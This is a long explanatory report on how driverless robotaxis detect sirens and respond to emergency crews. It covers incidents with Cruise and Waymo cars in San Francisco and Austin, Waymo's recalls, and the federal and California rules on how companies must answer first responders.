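Zhong (2023), an engineer at Amazon's Zoox, describes in *Building Ears for Robots* the six pairs of microphones placed around the company's robotaxi, partly because a vehicle's body muffles sound arriving from the far side. Their housing is based partly on the structure of barn owl feathers, to reduce wind noise while keeping out water and dust. Zoox tested the microphones in wind tunnels, in simulated rain and on tracks, and used loudspeakers at several angles to measure how well they picked up distant sounds. Zhong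 lists blind corners as a main reason for having the microphones, but gives no detection rates.

Tesla was slower to add sound, and its driver-assistance software at first recognised emergency vehicles by camera alone, according to the enthusiast site Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Start Using Audio and Vision in FSD V13.4*. Teslas had no outside microphones at the time, so the software was to use the one in the cabin, on the reasoning that sirens are loud enough for people to hear inside a moving car. That reasoning is weak, because drivers hear sirens late and locate them badly. The site also expected the Doppler effect to distinguish an approaching siren from an echo, but this can fail when an ambulance is driving away from the car and towards a building, because the echo off the building has a raised pitch, like that of an approaching siren.

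Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) describes robotaxis that use cameras and "sound detection technology" together to look for flashing lights and sirens. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025, before the service opened, Tesla drove a robotaxi alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street in Austin, with members of the city's working group present.

Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* states that sound detection is off by default until needed, but also that it detects nearby sirens automatically. Probably the microphone is always active and "off" means only that no audio leaves the car. The car processes siren sounds on board and cannot save them or send them to Tesla, even after a crash, unless the rider has opted in, though early-access riders share this data by default. This protects passengers' conversations but makes a missed siren hard to investigate.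 The software's logs might show that it detected nothing, but without a recording nobody can check whether a siren was sounding. Waymo avoids some of this difficulty by using outside microphones for sirens and keeping the cabin microphones off unless someone calls support.

Baidu's siren research is more detailed than anything the American companies have published, but Sun and colleagues ran their tests on research cars, so the results do not establish what Baidu's passenger-carrying robotaxis have on board.

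In cars that still have a driver, a detected siren usually leads to an alert. Teslarati reported in 2025 that Tesla's firmware contained a feature that would warn the driver of a siren and turn the music down, if the driver had allowed microphone use. Cerence, which sells siren detection software to carmakers, claims to recognise more than 1,500 siren sounds, at over 300 m with a car's built-in microphones and over 800 m with outside ones. A range of 300 m would be just enough to give drivers the notice they want, but Baidu's researchers could hardly hear their siren at a third of that distance. The claimed ranges are hard to judge without knowing the background noise, the car's speed and the false-alarm rate in the test.

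### Choosing a manoeuvre

To follow Waymo's rule of pulling over for a siren behind but yielding to one ahead, a car has to tell front from back, which two microphones alone cannot do. It also needs to know whether there is room to pull over. The main options are these:

| Response | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The siren is moving away or on another road | The ambulance turns towards the car |
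| Slow | The direction is still unclear | An ambulance behind loses time |
| Hold at the junction | The ambulance will cross ahead | The ambulance is behind and cannot get past |
| Pull over | The ambulance is behind and there is space at the side | The car stops with its tail still in the lane |
| Clear a blocked lane | The ambulance is behind and has no way round | The car enters the path of a second emergency vehicle |
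| Call remote assistance | The software finds no acceptable route | The answer comes after the ambulance has arrived |

Zhong proposes treating this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model decisions when sensors reveal only part of the situation. The machine assigns a probability to each state of the world and updates it with each new observation. It then picks the action with the best expected result over time, which may be to do nothing and keep observing. Zhong offers this as a framework for research and does not claim that Zoox's cars work this way.

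Suppose a car near a junction hears a siren and estimates a 90% chance that the ambulance is behind it and a 10% chance that the ambulance will cross ahead. If blocking the ambulance carries a penalty of 10 and driving into its path carries a penalty of 100, waiting at the junction has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Listening for another second is better than either if it adds a penalty of 1 and establishes where the ambulance is coming from.

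But at 50 km/h the car covers 14 m in that second, and may then be too close to the junction to stop before it. Slowing while it listens avoids this. With gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 32 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 12 m from 30 km/h, and slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes less than two seconds.

A full stop can be the worst choice for an ADS with an ambulance behind it. Stopping is the usual safe default when an ADS is in difficulty, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything. But on a street with parked cars on both sides and one free lane, a robotaxi that stops for the siren blocks the ambulance until the car moves again. It helps more by driving on to the next gap or side road. If the gap is 60 m ahead, the car reaches it in about 7 seconds at 30 km/h. A call to a remote worker, who first has to understand the scene, could easily take longer.

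An autonomous vehicle blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In July 2026, the US road safety regulator complained more generally about autonomous vehicles blocking ambulances, as Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. A blocked ambulance does not by itself show that the car failed to detect the siren.

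A siren close behind can also mean either that an ambulance needs to pass or that a police officer wants the car to stop and stay stopped. Tesla's plan has a separate response for each. When yielding, the robotaxi slows or pulls over to let the vehicle pass. When it detects an emergency vehicle following it with lights and sirens on, it pulls over, parks, switches off its autonomous mode and stays there until a Tesla employee moves it or switches the mode back on.

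An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi follows with lights and sirens on, as a police car does when making a traffic stop. If the software mistook the ambulance for a police car making a stop, the robotaxi would park at the first place it judged safe and would then need a person's help to make more room. Whether the vehicle behind overtakes when it has space is a good clue to which situation it is, but it comes late. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes a similar response when a police or emergency vehicle flashes its lights from behind. Waymo's staff can then ask the officer whether the car may leave.

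At an emergency scene, where the normal traffic rules may not apply, an automated vehicle often needs to turn round. Waymo learned from first responders that they find it more reassuring when the car starts the turn by reversing. Moving forward first would bring it closer to the crew, who cannot know that it is about to turn away.

### Talking to a car with no driver

A police officer can speak to staff about a Waymo car by phoning a 24-hour hotline, scanning a code on a front side window or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Staff can unlock the doors and lower the windows remotely. The officer can also ask for manual mode and then drive the car away. Waymo added this feature after first responders asked for it.

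Tesla's robotaxi lowers its front windows and calls support when it pulls over for a traffic stop. If support staff cannot move the car, a uniformed officer can show a badge to a camera on the door pillar and ask for control. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so nobody at the scene can drive it away. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) directs officers to a two-way audio system on the doors or to a phone line, and asks them not to treat passengers as the company's representatives. The vehicle can also play recorded messages, such as a warning that it is about to move, but a remote operator has to trigger each one.

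In all three arrangements, spoken words go to a person, not to the driving software. An officer who shouts at a moving robotaxi may therefore reach nobody. Tesla's automatic call, for example, starts only when the traffic stop does. Waymo promises in its guide that its vehicles will respond to "customary" instructions from first responders, but doesn't specify whether these include spoken ones. Tesla says its robotaxi should respond to clearly visible hand signals and follow a path marked by cones, both of which depend on cameras. No company has clearly described a robotaxi in service that acts directly on words spoken outside it, and a firefighter's shout of "Back up!" probably has no effect on any robotaxi now in service.

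The procedures also differ between companies. In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page listed 18 first-responder plans from 16 companies, so a firefighter in Texas may have to recognise the make of a vehicle before knowing how to talk to it. Companies try to solve this with training. Waymo's *First Responders* page reports in-person sessions for more than 35,000 people at over 150 agencies, but these figures don't show how quickly a trained crew can get a stopped car out of the way.

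### What remote staff can do

Waymo divides the work among three teams. Remote assistance staff help cars with difficult situations and pass on any contact with first responders. An event response team talks to the crew at the scene, confirms that the car will stay still and explains how to disable it. Roadside staff travel to the car and can move it. Separate support staff speak to police through the car and keep the passengers informed. An urgent request may therefore pass from one team to another before the car is moved.

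US Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies and found that their remote workers mostly give guidance or approve a plan, which the ADS then carries out; the workers generally do not steer. At a fire in Las Vegas in June 2026, for example, a Zoox employee told a robotaxi that had stopped in heavy smoke to reverse, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The article attributes the problem to smoke and a lack of cones, and sound is not known to have played a part.

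This arrangement keeps the car's own collision avoidance working and works better over a poor connection than remote steering would. But the worker can only choose actions the software can carry out, and every exchange takes time. Markey found that the companies' standards for connection delay varied, and that all seven refused to disclose how often staff step in. Waymo has claimed that its cars now resolve the "vast majority" of unexpected stops without help. The others could still include many of the emergency scenes, which are unusual and hard to interpret.

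### Should the software act on speech directly?

Letting the ADS understand speech would remove the delay, but it would also let anyone within earshot influence the car. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* (2026) reported that passengers can already chat with Waymo's Ojai while it drives, though chatting with the car is very different from controlling its driving.

*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, published in February 2026, examined what happens when a passenger's words affect the car's path. Annotators watched short driving clips and wrote the instruction a taxi passenger might have given to produce the car's motion, such as "turn at the stop sign". The researchers gave these instructions to an experimental AI planner, along with the camera images. With the planner's worst failures excluded, the average distance between the planned path and the car's actual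 path fell from 2.879 to 2.732, about 5%. Instructions of 9 to 12 words helped most.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the annotators already knew where the car went and their instructions gave the planner part of the answer. The tests also only compared planned paths with recordings, so they didn't show what would happen if a car followed a bad instruction. They did show that wording changes the path, and that a mumbled or misheard phrase could too. The researchers therefore recommend treating a passenger's speech as "untrusted, high-level input". The planner would take a request to pull over into account, but the software would still check that the kerb was clear.

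They want speech from outside the car to make the vehicle more cautious. They began with how a vehicle reads a traffic officer's gestures. In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, AI models that interpret images had F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39 for classifying traffic gestures, compared with 0.70 for an expert. The models had particular trouble telling when the officer was addressing their own car. Human drivers often work this out from a whistle or shout that comes while the officer is facing them.

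The proposed system would use a detector to listen for sirens, horns, whistles and urgent shouts, and give each a time and a confidence score. A speech recogniser would then reduce any words to a short list of commands, such as "stop", "slow", "go" and "back up", for the software to compare with what the cameras show. If the meaning remained uncertain, the car would slow, yield or ask a driver to take over. The researchers have not built this audio system, and their gesture tests included no sound.

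Some commands on that list are riskier than others. A car that wrongly obeys "stop" will usually just be delayed, but one that wrongly obeys "go" or "back up" may hit someone. It would make sense to require much stronger evidence for commands that set the car moving, such as a matching gesture from a person in uniform and a clear path. "Stop" can still be abused, since a prankster could halt a robotaxi by shouting, perhaps in front of an ambulance.

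Recognising the speaker's voice would not solve this. Fraunhofer's research car can restrict spoken commands to authorised people, which suits an owner who wants to open the boot, but a firefighter at an emergency scene is almost never among them. Tesla's badge check works for strangers, but only when the car is stationary and an employee is on the line.

When a vehicle hands control to a driver, the driver must be fit to take over. The same researchers tried to detect alcohol intoxication from the speech of 18 people, recorded both sober and over the US legal limit. Their best system classified 61.1% of the clips correctly, which is little better than guessing.

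### Alerts that need no microphone

An emergency vehicle can also send out its position, speed and heading digitally, so that a receiving car can calculate whether their paths will cross. Buildings do not muffle this message as they would a siren, especially if it travels over the mobile phone network, and echoes do not obscure the emergency vehicle's direction. The message could also give drivers the longer notice they prefer and reveal a second ambulance following the first.

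The message has to be recent, however, because an ambulance travelling at 20 m/s will be 40 m from its reported position after a two-second delay. Satellite positioning is also less accurate between tall buildings, where it could place the ambulance on the wrong street. If the ambulance turns off before it reaches the car, the alert becomes the kind of false alarm that made drivers in Weibull and colleagues' study slower to respond the next time. The receiving car also needs to verify the sender, or a forged message could clear a road.

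The biggest limit is that a car relying on these alerts would miss every emergency vehicle without a transmitter, so the absence of an alert would not mean that the road was clear.

Dispatchers and crews can also tell a company which places its vehicles should avoid. Tesla lets first responders report a closure by phone if they give their name, agency, badge number, the reason for the closure, and its latitude and longitude. The company then keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away for about an hour, or longer if the caller asks. This could keep cars out of an emergency scene before their sensors can detect it. But someone has to make the call while dealing with the emergency, and it covers only Tesla's vehicles. It also does little for an ambulance on its way to the scene, which at 20 m/s would travel from the edge of the closed area to its centre in about 15 seconds.

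## What has gone wrong between automated vehicles and emergency services?

At about 10:20 p.m. on 17 August 2023, a fire engine on its way to an emergency struck a robotaxi at the junction of Polk and Turk Streets in San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It had a green light, while the fire engine had a red light and had moved into the oncoming lane to get past it. The robotaxi's only passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe.

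Companies rarely disclose what their cars detected before a crash, but Cruise did after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. According to the account it published soon afterwards, the car identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and recognised the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings hide the side street at that corner, so the fire engine was already very close. The software also had trouble predicting the fire engine's path because it was on the wrong side of the road. The car calculated that a collision was likely and braked, but too late to avoid it.

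If this account is right, the car detected the siren and failed at a later step. Cruise didn't say whether the car knew which street the siren was on. It attributed the braking to the risk of collision, not to the siren, so it is unclear what the car did between hearing the fire engine and seeing it. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a common limit in the city, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. From 15 mph it needs less than 8 m. Slowing at the first sound of the siren could have made a large difference if there was time. Cruise gave no times or distances, so "as soon as" could mean one second before the impact or five seconds before it.

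A human driver with a green light might have done no better, given how badly people locate sirens from inside a car.

### San Francisco's log

The city's fire department had been complaining about robotaxis for months. By early August 2023 it had logged 55 incidents that year of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by driving into emergency scenes or stopping in front of fire engines. In January, firefighters could keep a Cruise car from driving over their hoses only by breaking its front window. The city's description of the incident mentions only "efforts" to stop the car, which may well have included shouting.

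Fire crews wrote these reports, and Cruise disputed some of their claims. The fire department said that three days before the collision, two stationary Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise replied that one of the cars had soon left and that other traffic, including another ambulance, had driven past the second. Both accounts could be true if the ambulance crew thought the gap was too narrow.

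Cruise also said that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023. Set against the 55 incidents in the fire department's log, some of which involved Waymo's cars, that is roughly one incident per 3,000 encounters, but this is not a reliable failure rate. Cruise's total presumably includes ambulances that merely passed in the other direction, which gave its cars little to get wrong, and the log includes only incidents that a crew noticed and had time to write up. The log is therefore good evidence of the kinds of failure that occurred, but not of their frequency.

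### Austin, 1 March 2026

The blocked ambulance in Austin is better documented than most such cases because a bystander filmed it and city officials later described it at a public hearing. According to their account, reported by the Austin Chronicle, the first emergency call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street came in at 1:58 a.m. The shooting killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15 others. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, apparently while turning round, and blocked the ambulance.

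A Waymo robotaxi blocked emergency medical services responding to a mass shooting in Austin while on its way to pick up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*. In a video of the incident, the robotaxi fills the street and inches forward as a police car pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to Waymo's staff through the car's speaker. After at least a minute, the robotaxi drives into a parking garage.

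Officials from the ambulance service differ on what the ambulance did. A spokesperson told Axios that the officer had moved the car quickly so that crews could proceed, but a commander said at the hearing on 29 April that the ambulance had taken another route. The service did not think the delay had significantly affected patient care or the wider response. However, the same blockage would delay an ambulance longer on a road with no alternative route than in a downtown street grid.

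Neither account establishes whether the ambulance's siren was on or whether the robotaxi detected it. The car may have moved slowly forward because it had recognised the ambulance and was looking for a way out, in which case it failed at deciding or acting. It might equally have been stuck halfway through a turn without having detected the ambulance. Waymo said it had given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event, so the company may well know the answer.

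A second obstruction that night received less attention and was arguably worse. Minutes after the first, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, but four or five Waymos were backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them. For several minutes, through several traffic light cycles, firefighters and police used hand signals to tell the cars to continue south, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

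Better sound detection would probably not have solved this, because the crews were giving hand signals in plain view and the cars did not respond. An Austin police lieutenant said at the hearing that automated vehicles tend to obey traffic lights over officers, but that does not explain why these cars also stayed still through several green lights. More likely, they had recognised an emergency scene and stopped, which is the usual default when the software is unsure. Several cars running the same software all stopped at the same time.

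The city had also expected Waymo to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away from a major emergency. The closure was slow to take effect, and the ambulance commander said the closed area was "significantly smaller" than expected. A late closure does not help cars already inside the area, which then depend on hand signals or a phone call.

Firefighters in Austin had a different problem in October 2025, when a Waymo entered a fire scene, reversed over a hose and became stuck once the hose filled with pressurised water. The car may have been starting a turn in reverse, which Waymo's cars do to reassure crews, but this only works if the car can detect what is on the road behind it.

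### When the officer disappears from view

In November 2026, Waymo issued a vehicle recall acknowledging a defect in how its cars obey people directing traffic. A vehicle recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, filed in the US with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one about closed freeway lanes and one about junctions where a person directs traffic. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily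 blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

At first, the car evidently detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. The software probably kept the car stopped only while it could detect the gesture. A human driver who has been told to wait remembers the instruction and waits for the officer to cancel it, even if a bus comes between them.

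Engineers who give the software a memory must also decide how long it should last. A 12-metre bus moving at 5 m/s hides the officer for two or three seconds, so a short memory is enough. A fire engine that parks in the way could hide the officer for ten minutes, and the officer may have left by the time it moves. The car will drive into a closed junction if the memory expires too soon, but if it lasts too long, the car becomes another stationary robotaxi that someone has to report by phone. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

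Sound could also have helped here, although the reports mention no whistle or spoken order. A bus that hides an officer's raised hand blocks much less of a shout of "stay there". If the car had detected such a shout after losing sight of the officer, it would have had new evidence that the order still applied.

### The highway patrol's traffic break

The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows a whole freeway with a manoeuvre called a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how one or more patrol cars join the road with their lights on and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead in which crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. There are no signs or cones, so drivers have to infer what to do from how the patrol cars move.

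In November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 near San Francisco tried to get past a California Highway Patrol blockade. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the patrol was holding traffic back while crews cleared debris. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and gave up when one of them swerved into the gap. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a faster approach, in which the car sped past other traffic and came dangerously close to a patrol car. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. It also used its turn signal at one point, which suggests that the software had planned to overtake the patrol cars as it would any slow vehicles.

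The Waymo therefore seems to have misinterpreted the patrol cars. They were directly ahead with their lights on, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the Waymo failed to detect them. The accounts don't mention sirens, but a siren would have indicated only that an emergency vehicle was close, not that the Waymo had to stay behind it. The patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so remote staff had no warning from the officers that they had closed the road.

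The date is uncertain. Potter gives it as Friday 6 November, and Maxwell as Tuesday 10 November. Rivers places the incident a day after three Waymos drove into a construction zone, which supports the later date because the recall documents list three closed-lane incidents on 9 November. If it happened on the 10th, the car should already have had the update for hand-directed traffic. That wouldn't necessarily mean the update had failed, because a patrol car weaving across a freeway looks nothing like an officer with a raised hand. Rivers treats the traffic break as part of the recall over closed lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a lasting fix. Waymo had meanwhile taken its cars off freeways nationwide, after California banned them from freeways in the state.

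### Two rules at a school bus

In the US, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and traffic must wait until the lights are off and the sign is retracted. Waymo's cars began to break this rule in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo had pulled out of a side street and driven across the front of a stopped bus.

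The recall that followed shows how one safety rule can defeat another. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

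The feature existed before the fault, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo has not published the calculation, but a simple example shows how such a change could cause the fault. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 5 to driving past a stop arm and a penalty of 10 to blocking a priority vehicle. If the software estimates a 20% chance that the bus is trying to move, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the car stays where it is. If the new prediction method raises that estimate to 60%, waiting has an expected penalty of 6, so the car drives past the stop arm even though the rule about school buses has not changed.

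Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October. The company sent the fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to file a recall. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

After the update, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In the example, this is like treating the stop arm as a fixed rule instead of one factor in the calculation. A Waymo that has stopped for a school bus will now presumably hold up an ambulance behind it, which is probably right when children may be crossing.

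The filing does not mention sirens, and its examples of priority vehicles are buses. But a car should also get out of the way when it hears an ambulance behind it, so the same conflict could arise. If the software gave a siren more weight than what the cameras showed, a false alarm from the siren detector could send the car past a stop arm or a person directing traffic. In such a design, a better siren detector makes the car safer only if the rules about when to stay still take priority over the siren.

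Waymo had a similar problem on freeways, where its cars drove at speed into construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), the company said the cars may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Within weeks of the update, school officials in Austin counted at least five more violations, even though Waymo had reportedly fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo released it in stages over 12 days. The school district complained that the updates were taking effect too slowly and "not working as intended", and asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children.

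The fault in the recall appears not to have been the only one. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that by 1 December 2025, Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin since the start of the school year, and schools in Atlanta knew of at least six similar incidents. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's had another cause or remained unexplained.

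In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's fix had stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

Similar totals before and after the fix could still reflect a large drop in the rate of violations, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the fix had been in place for nearly a year when the query opened. Six violations a month before the fix and one a month after it would each total about 12. In Austin the rate does seem to have fallen. The Austin Chronicle reported at least 25 citations by the end of April 2026, which would be about five more in the five months after 1 December, compared with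 20 in less than four months before it. Comparing the number of violations per stopped bus before and after the update would settle whether the rate fell. Even at a much lower rate, the cars would still be passing buses with children nearby, for reasons that the update did not remove.

### Why so few cases turn on sound

The Cruise collision is the only one of these incidents for which there is a public statement that the vehicle detected a siren. Sound may have mattered in the others too, but a witness who sees a robotaxi blocking an ambulance can't tell whether its microphones picked up the siren, and the company that has the logs has little reason to publish them. Tesla's robotaxis may not even have made a recording.

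Level crossings should provide clearer cases, because bells and train horns are loud and their meaning is obvious. In 2025 several Tesla owners told NBC News that Tesla's driver-assistance software had failed to stop at crossings, in some cases with lights flashing or gates coming down. Unlike robotaxis, these cars had a driver who was responsible for taking over. Bells may have been ringing too, but the owners described a failure to react to things that were plainly visible. A microphone could have served as a backup without needing to locate the train, since a ringing bell is reason enough to stop before the tracks.

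Shouted commands are even harder to find in the record. People who stand in front of a robotaxi waving their arms are probably shouting too, but officials in Austin described only the hand signals. No company has clearly described a robotaxi that acts on words spoken outside it, so a car that ignored a crew's shouts would be working as designed, and the incident would be recorded as a failure to follow directions.

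### How much do the counts prove?

Austin's public dashboard has logged 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023. They include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and failures to follow police directions. The city does not verify the reports, and many do not involve emergency crews. Without the number of miles driven or ambulances encountered, the total cannot show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do.

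Waymo answers such criticism by saying that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, in Campus Safety, quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who cited "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" after the school-bus violations. Peña added that high standards also meant recognising when the cars should behave better. These differences are large, and they matter more to most people on the road than the incidents fire departments have logged.

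But they do not address the fire departments' complaint. A robotaxi that stops across a street in front of an ambulance has not crashed, so if a patient dies because of the delay, a comparison of crash rates will not include the death. Stopping whenever it is unsure may even improve a car's crash record while causing it to block emergency vehicles more often.

Human drivers block ambulances too, but they usually move within seconds if a paramedic shouts at them. The officer on Nueces Street needed at least a minute, and the crews at Guadalupe needed several. Comparing how long each blocked ambulance is delayed would therefore be fairer than comparing how often cars get in the way. Neither the cities nor the companies have published the length of these delays, for robotaxis or for human drivers.

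Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If the rate of failures per car stayed the same, emergency crews would face five times as many failures. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a fault in one software release reaches thousands of cars within weeks. Fixes also spread quickly, and Waymo delivered one to its whole fleet in 12 days once it had found the school-bus fault. But it did not find the fault until October, after its cars had begun to pass stopped buses.

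## What do regulators require, and what have they found?

NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless vehicles in an open letter dated 8 July 2026 that it had found a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to "basic safety conditions like flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire, and traffic cones".

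NHTSA's list does not include sirens. The list only gives examples, and some of the blocked ambulances may well have had their sirens on, so the omission does not mean NHTSA was satisfied with how the vehicles respond to sound. But a camera can see everything on the list, and most of the items mark places where crews are already working. A siren matters most earlier, while the crew is still on its way. The letter does not describe individual cases, so it is unknown in how many of them sound played a part.

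NHTSA called the failing a "functional insufficiency", a term used in ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions. It means that the vehicle works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. An example is software that nobody designed to act on a police whistle, as opposed to a fault such as a dead microphone. NHTSA also denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Waymo's own figure of about one active emergency vehicle every 100 miles supports that view.

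### What came of the letter

NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Neither side seems to have published what the companies proposed. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice dated 31 July, describes several earlier meetings with the industry but not these.

The letter had little legal force. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing, that it named no company and set no performance standard. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, the main target was clearly Waymo, but by mid-July NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, though it often does so for similar concerns. NHTSA reminded the companies that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but Axios found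 it unclear what the equivalent would be for a company.

On 30 July NHTSA announced measures including the first update of its guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. It asked for comments on several subjects, including how the vehicles should deal with emergency crews. *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) summarises the reply from NACTO, an association of more than 100 North American cities and transit agencies, which complained that crews cannot move the vehicles quickly from emergency scenes. Federal guidance is voluntary, so a company could ignore NHTSA's final recommendations.

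The same package allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis into commercial service each year for two years. It also included a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of the engineering body SAE to develop a national performance standard. Zoox could therefore add up to 5,000 robotaxis before that partnership ends.

Congress may act sooner through the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July with the support of San Francisco's leaders (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). According to Fischer, the bill would require a hotline that answers emergency crews within 30 seconds, and would let officials close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews. Companies that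 broke these rules would face civil penalties, which could not be imposed under the letter.

### What US federal law can do

The US does not approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. None of these standards yet covers how an automated driving system drives, so there is no federal test of whether a car gives way to a siren. Some vehicles need an exemption because they lack a steering wheel or other equipment that the standards presuppose, and NHTSA can attach conditions to the exemption. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car usually needs no exemption.

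NHTSA can still act after something goes wrong by ordering a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Companies usually file a recall themselves once an investigation is under way, as Waymo did with its school-bus recall. A vehicle can be defective without breaking any specific standard, so the power is broad enough to cover a robotaxi that fails to respond to sirens. But NHTSA first has to learn of the problem, and its main source of information is crash reports.

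Under a standing order from 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving an ADS. NHTSA received 517 such reports between mid-June and the end of 2025. It says its contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. The order does not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it, so NHTSA has to rely on complaints, news reports and local officials to learn about the kind of incident its letter describes.

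On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began a process that it expects to produce at least one new federal safety standard for automated driving. By law, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and set its requirements in objective terms. A requirement to "respond appropriately to emergency vehicles" would probably fail the last condition, because two laboratories could disagree about whether the same car had passed. An objective version would have to specify the siren's sound pattern and loudness, the background noise, the position of any buildings and the time within which the car must yield. NHTSA has so far published nothing that settles whether the standard will include such a test.

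### California's rules

California has gone further than the federal government, and its rules are unusually specific about some things. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new regulations in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the following requirements have applied to driverless cars in commercial service since 1 July 2026:

| Subject | Requirement |
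|---|---|
| Phone line for emergency crews | Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds |
| Voice link on the vehicle | A crew member must reach such staff within 30 seconds |
| Moving the vehicle | Staff must be able to immobilise it, move it as directed or let the official move it |
| Closing an area | The company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message |

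An official can close an area with any message that identifies it by address, junction or coordinates. The law allows dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to send these messages, according to the text published by FindLaw. This is easier than Tesla's procedure, which requires the caller to give a badge number and the latitude and longitude.

California's regulation gives a company two minutes to instruct its vehicle to leave the area or take a detour, but the vehicle may take longer to carry out the instruction. FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* overstated the requirement by reporting that the company must get the vehicle out of the area or onto a detour within two minutes. A robotaxi stuck between fire engines could receive the instruction at once and still be there ten minutes later.

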